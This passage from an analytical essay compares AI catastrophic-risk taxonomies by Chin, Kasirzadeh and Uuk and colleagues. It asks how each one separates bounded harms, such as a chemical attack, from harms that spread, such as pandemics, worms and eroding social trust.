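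These doubts justify an "uncertain" value for mass manipulation and loss of control. They also show why an assessor should ask separately about a single incident and about the process that produces incidents. But doubt about borderline cases is a poor reason to ignore clear ones, and it doesn't explain the pairing of chemical and biological risks. Nerve agents can't reproduce, whereas smallpox spreads from person to person.

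For the safety frameworks, the difficulty of testing is probably a better explanation. A developer can test whether a model helps someone with laboratory problems, but checking whether the resulting pathogen would spread might require making it, which would be far too dangerous. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that it can measure, and a test of laboratory help fits that rule better than an estimate of how a disease would spread. The difficulty of testing limits what a company can claim about new pathogens, but a company could still separate known ones, because doctors know that smallpox spreads from person to person and anthrax normally doesn't.

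### Chin's seven dimensions

Researchers have proposed finer classifications. Chin describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions and links each dimension to ways of managing the risk. The table gives the codes from Chin's summary for the four risks closest to the cases above. The other two risks are environmental and geopolitical.

| Dimension | What it records | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
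|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause it | Humans | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several that interact | Single-agent | Single-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
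| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm extends to third parties | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one | First-order | First-order | First-order | First-order |

The published codes don't separate the chemical attack from the pathogen, because CBRN is a single row. Cyber offence differs from CBRN only in who causes it, so a worm gets nearly the same codes as a nerve agent. Chin also lists AI-enabled mass surveillance as a risk with dimensions similar to CBRN's.

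The dimensions could separate bounded from unbounded harm if someone applied them to narrower risks. Chin associates non-linear pathways with feedback loops, cascades and extreme events. An epidemic has a feedback loop because infected people infect others, while a chemical release doesn't, so an analyst could code the pathogen as non-linear and the chemical as linear. The responses would also differ, since Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods that study interactions between parts of a system for non-linear ones.

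Reach would need a clearer definition first. Chin calls a risk internalised if its effects mostly stay with the people directly involved in the activity, and externalised if they extend to others. The victims of an epidemic usually had nothing to do with the attack, so "internalised" is an odd code for CBRN. But "externalised" wouldn't distinguish an epidemic from a poison gas attack, because passers-by who breathe the gas are third parties too.

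The historical examples also show how broad categories can mislead. Chin's example for biological risk is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax doesn't normally spread between people, so a bounded attack represents a category that also includes pandemics. Chin's example for cyber risk is Stuxnet, which did spread by itself.

The main drawback of this approach is the number of judgements it requires. Applying all seven dimensions to the 1,612 entries in the March 2025 version of the MIT repository would take 11,284 decisions. Some would be arguable, and Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Chin codes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the detailed discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary. The codes also leave out severity, probability and reversibility,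 although Chin cites earlier work that lists reversibility as a dimension. A team that only wanted to know whether a harm spreads would need to code only linearity, after separating chemical from biological weapons.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks how bounded harms could combine. Under the "decisive hypothesis", an AI catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another shock, which may be modest, causes an irreversible collapse.

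The argument depends on connections between systems. A disturbance in one system, such as a faulty trading program, can spread to others and grow as they react. If it pushes them past a tipping point, they change abruptly and may not return to their former state. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse.

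Suppose a society begins with 100 units of resilience, loses 3 in each shock and regains 2 before the next. It collapses at the 98th shock, when its resilience reaches zero. If it regains all 3 each time, it never collapses. In this example, reversibility affects boundedness, because whether a series of bounded harms has a ceiling depends on how quickly society recovers between them.

For the six cases, this would mean also asking how each harm affects systems that other people rely on. The harm of voice-clone fraud to one victim would still be bounded, but an assessor would also ask whether repeated fraud makes people stop trusting phone calls and banks. Mass manipulation could make it harder for a government to respond to the next crisis. The US laws usually don't count these effects, partly because they don't come from a single incident.

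Kasirzadeh's distinction wouldn't separate the chemical attack from the biological one, because both can be sudden. AI-assisted pathogens also appear in the 2040 scenario, as one of several threats that weaken society. The same pathogen could cause the whole catastrophe or contribute to a slower collapse.

The approach would be hard to apply because it requires measuring resilience and finding the tipping point. Kasirzadeh suggests using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring to set critical thresholds, but leaves their values to other work. In the calculation above, raising the recovery from 2 units to 3 prevents an otherwise certain collapse, and nobody can measure a whole society's recovery that precisely.

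Critics can also point out that systems often recover. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for gradual loss of control, automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from US share values, but the market rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash shows that small causes can cascade, but it is weak evidence that the result will be permanent. Without some test of permanence, almost any social problem could count as a step towards collapse, and the class would be too large to help set priorities.

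### Uuk's categories of systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 documents and, using the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. It lists the categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with time and context, and it doesn't judge how plausible each risk is.

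The chemical attack and the pathogen belong under "Warfare", which covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Cyber warfare belongs under "Security", manipulation could go under "Information" or "Democracy", and loss of control belongs under "Control". Voice-clone fraud has no obvious place unless it becomes large enough to affect the economy or public trust.

The category "Irreversible change" covers lasting harm to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships that may be difficult or impossible to undo. The scheme gives permanence more prominence than most do, but as a separate category instead of a property that any risk can have. A pandemic that began with a weapon and killed millions would therefore go under "Warfare", although the deaths would be irreversible. "Irreversible change" would include a gradual loss of friendships, even if some people later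 made new friends.

The list of sources could be more useful for judging whether harm has a ceiling. It includes connections between AI networks that let a failure in one part cascade through the rest, and the widespread use of a few dominant models, which could all fail in the same way. But the entry on modified pathogens mentions only that AI could make them more lethal or resistant to treatment. It omits transmissibility, which determines whether an outbreak grows.

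If someone matched each source to the risks it contributes to, users could see which risks have a source that lets harm spread. This would mean checking 650 possible links between the 13 categories and 50 sources. Some of that work might need repeating, because the taxonomy is a first version based on a rapid review and Uuk and colleagues planned to refine it.

They also observe that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than sudden events. That description fits the erosion of trust but not the release of a pathogen, where one act can cause growing harm within a few weeks. Both harms may be unbounded, so how quickly a harm develops is a poor guide to what, if anything, limits it.

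Adding a single field would take less work than any of these proposals. Assessors could record whether one case can cause another without further action by the person or system that started it. They could answer "no" for a nerve agent, "yes" for smallpox or a computer worm, and "uncertain" for a manipulation campaign. They would still have to list chemical and biological weapons separately, because no single answer is right for both.
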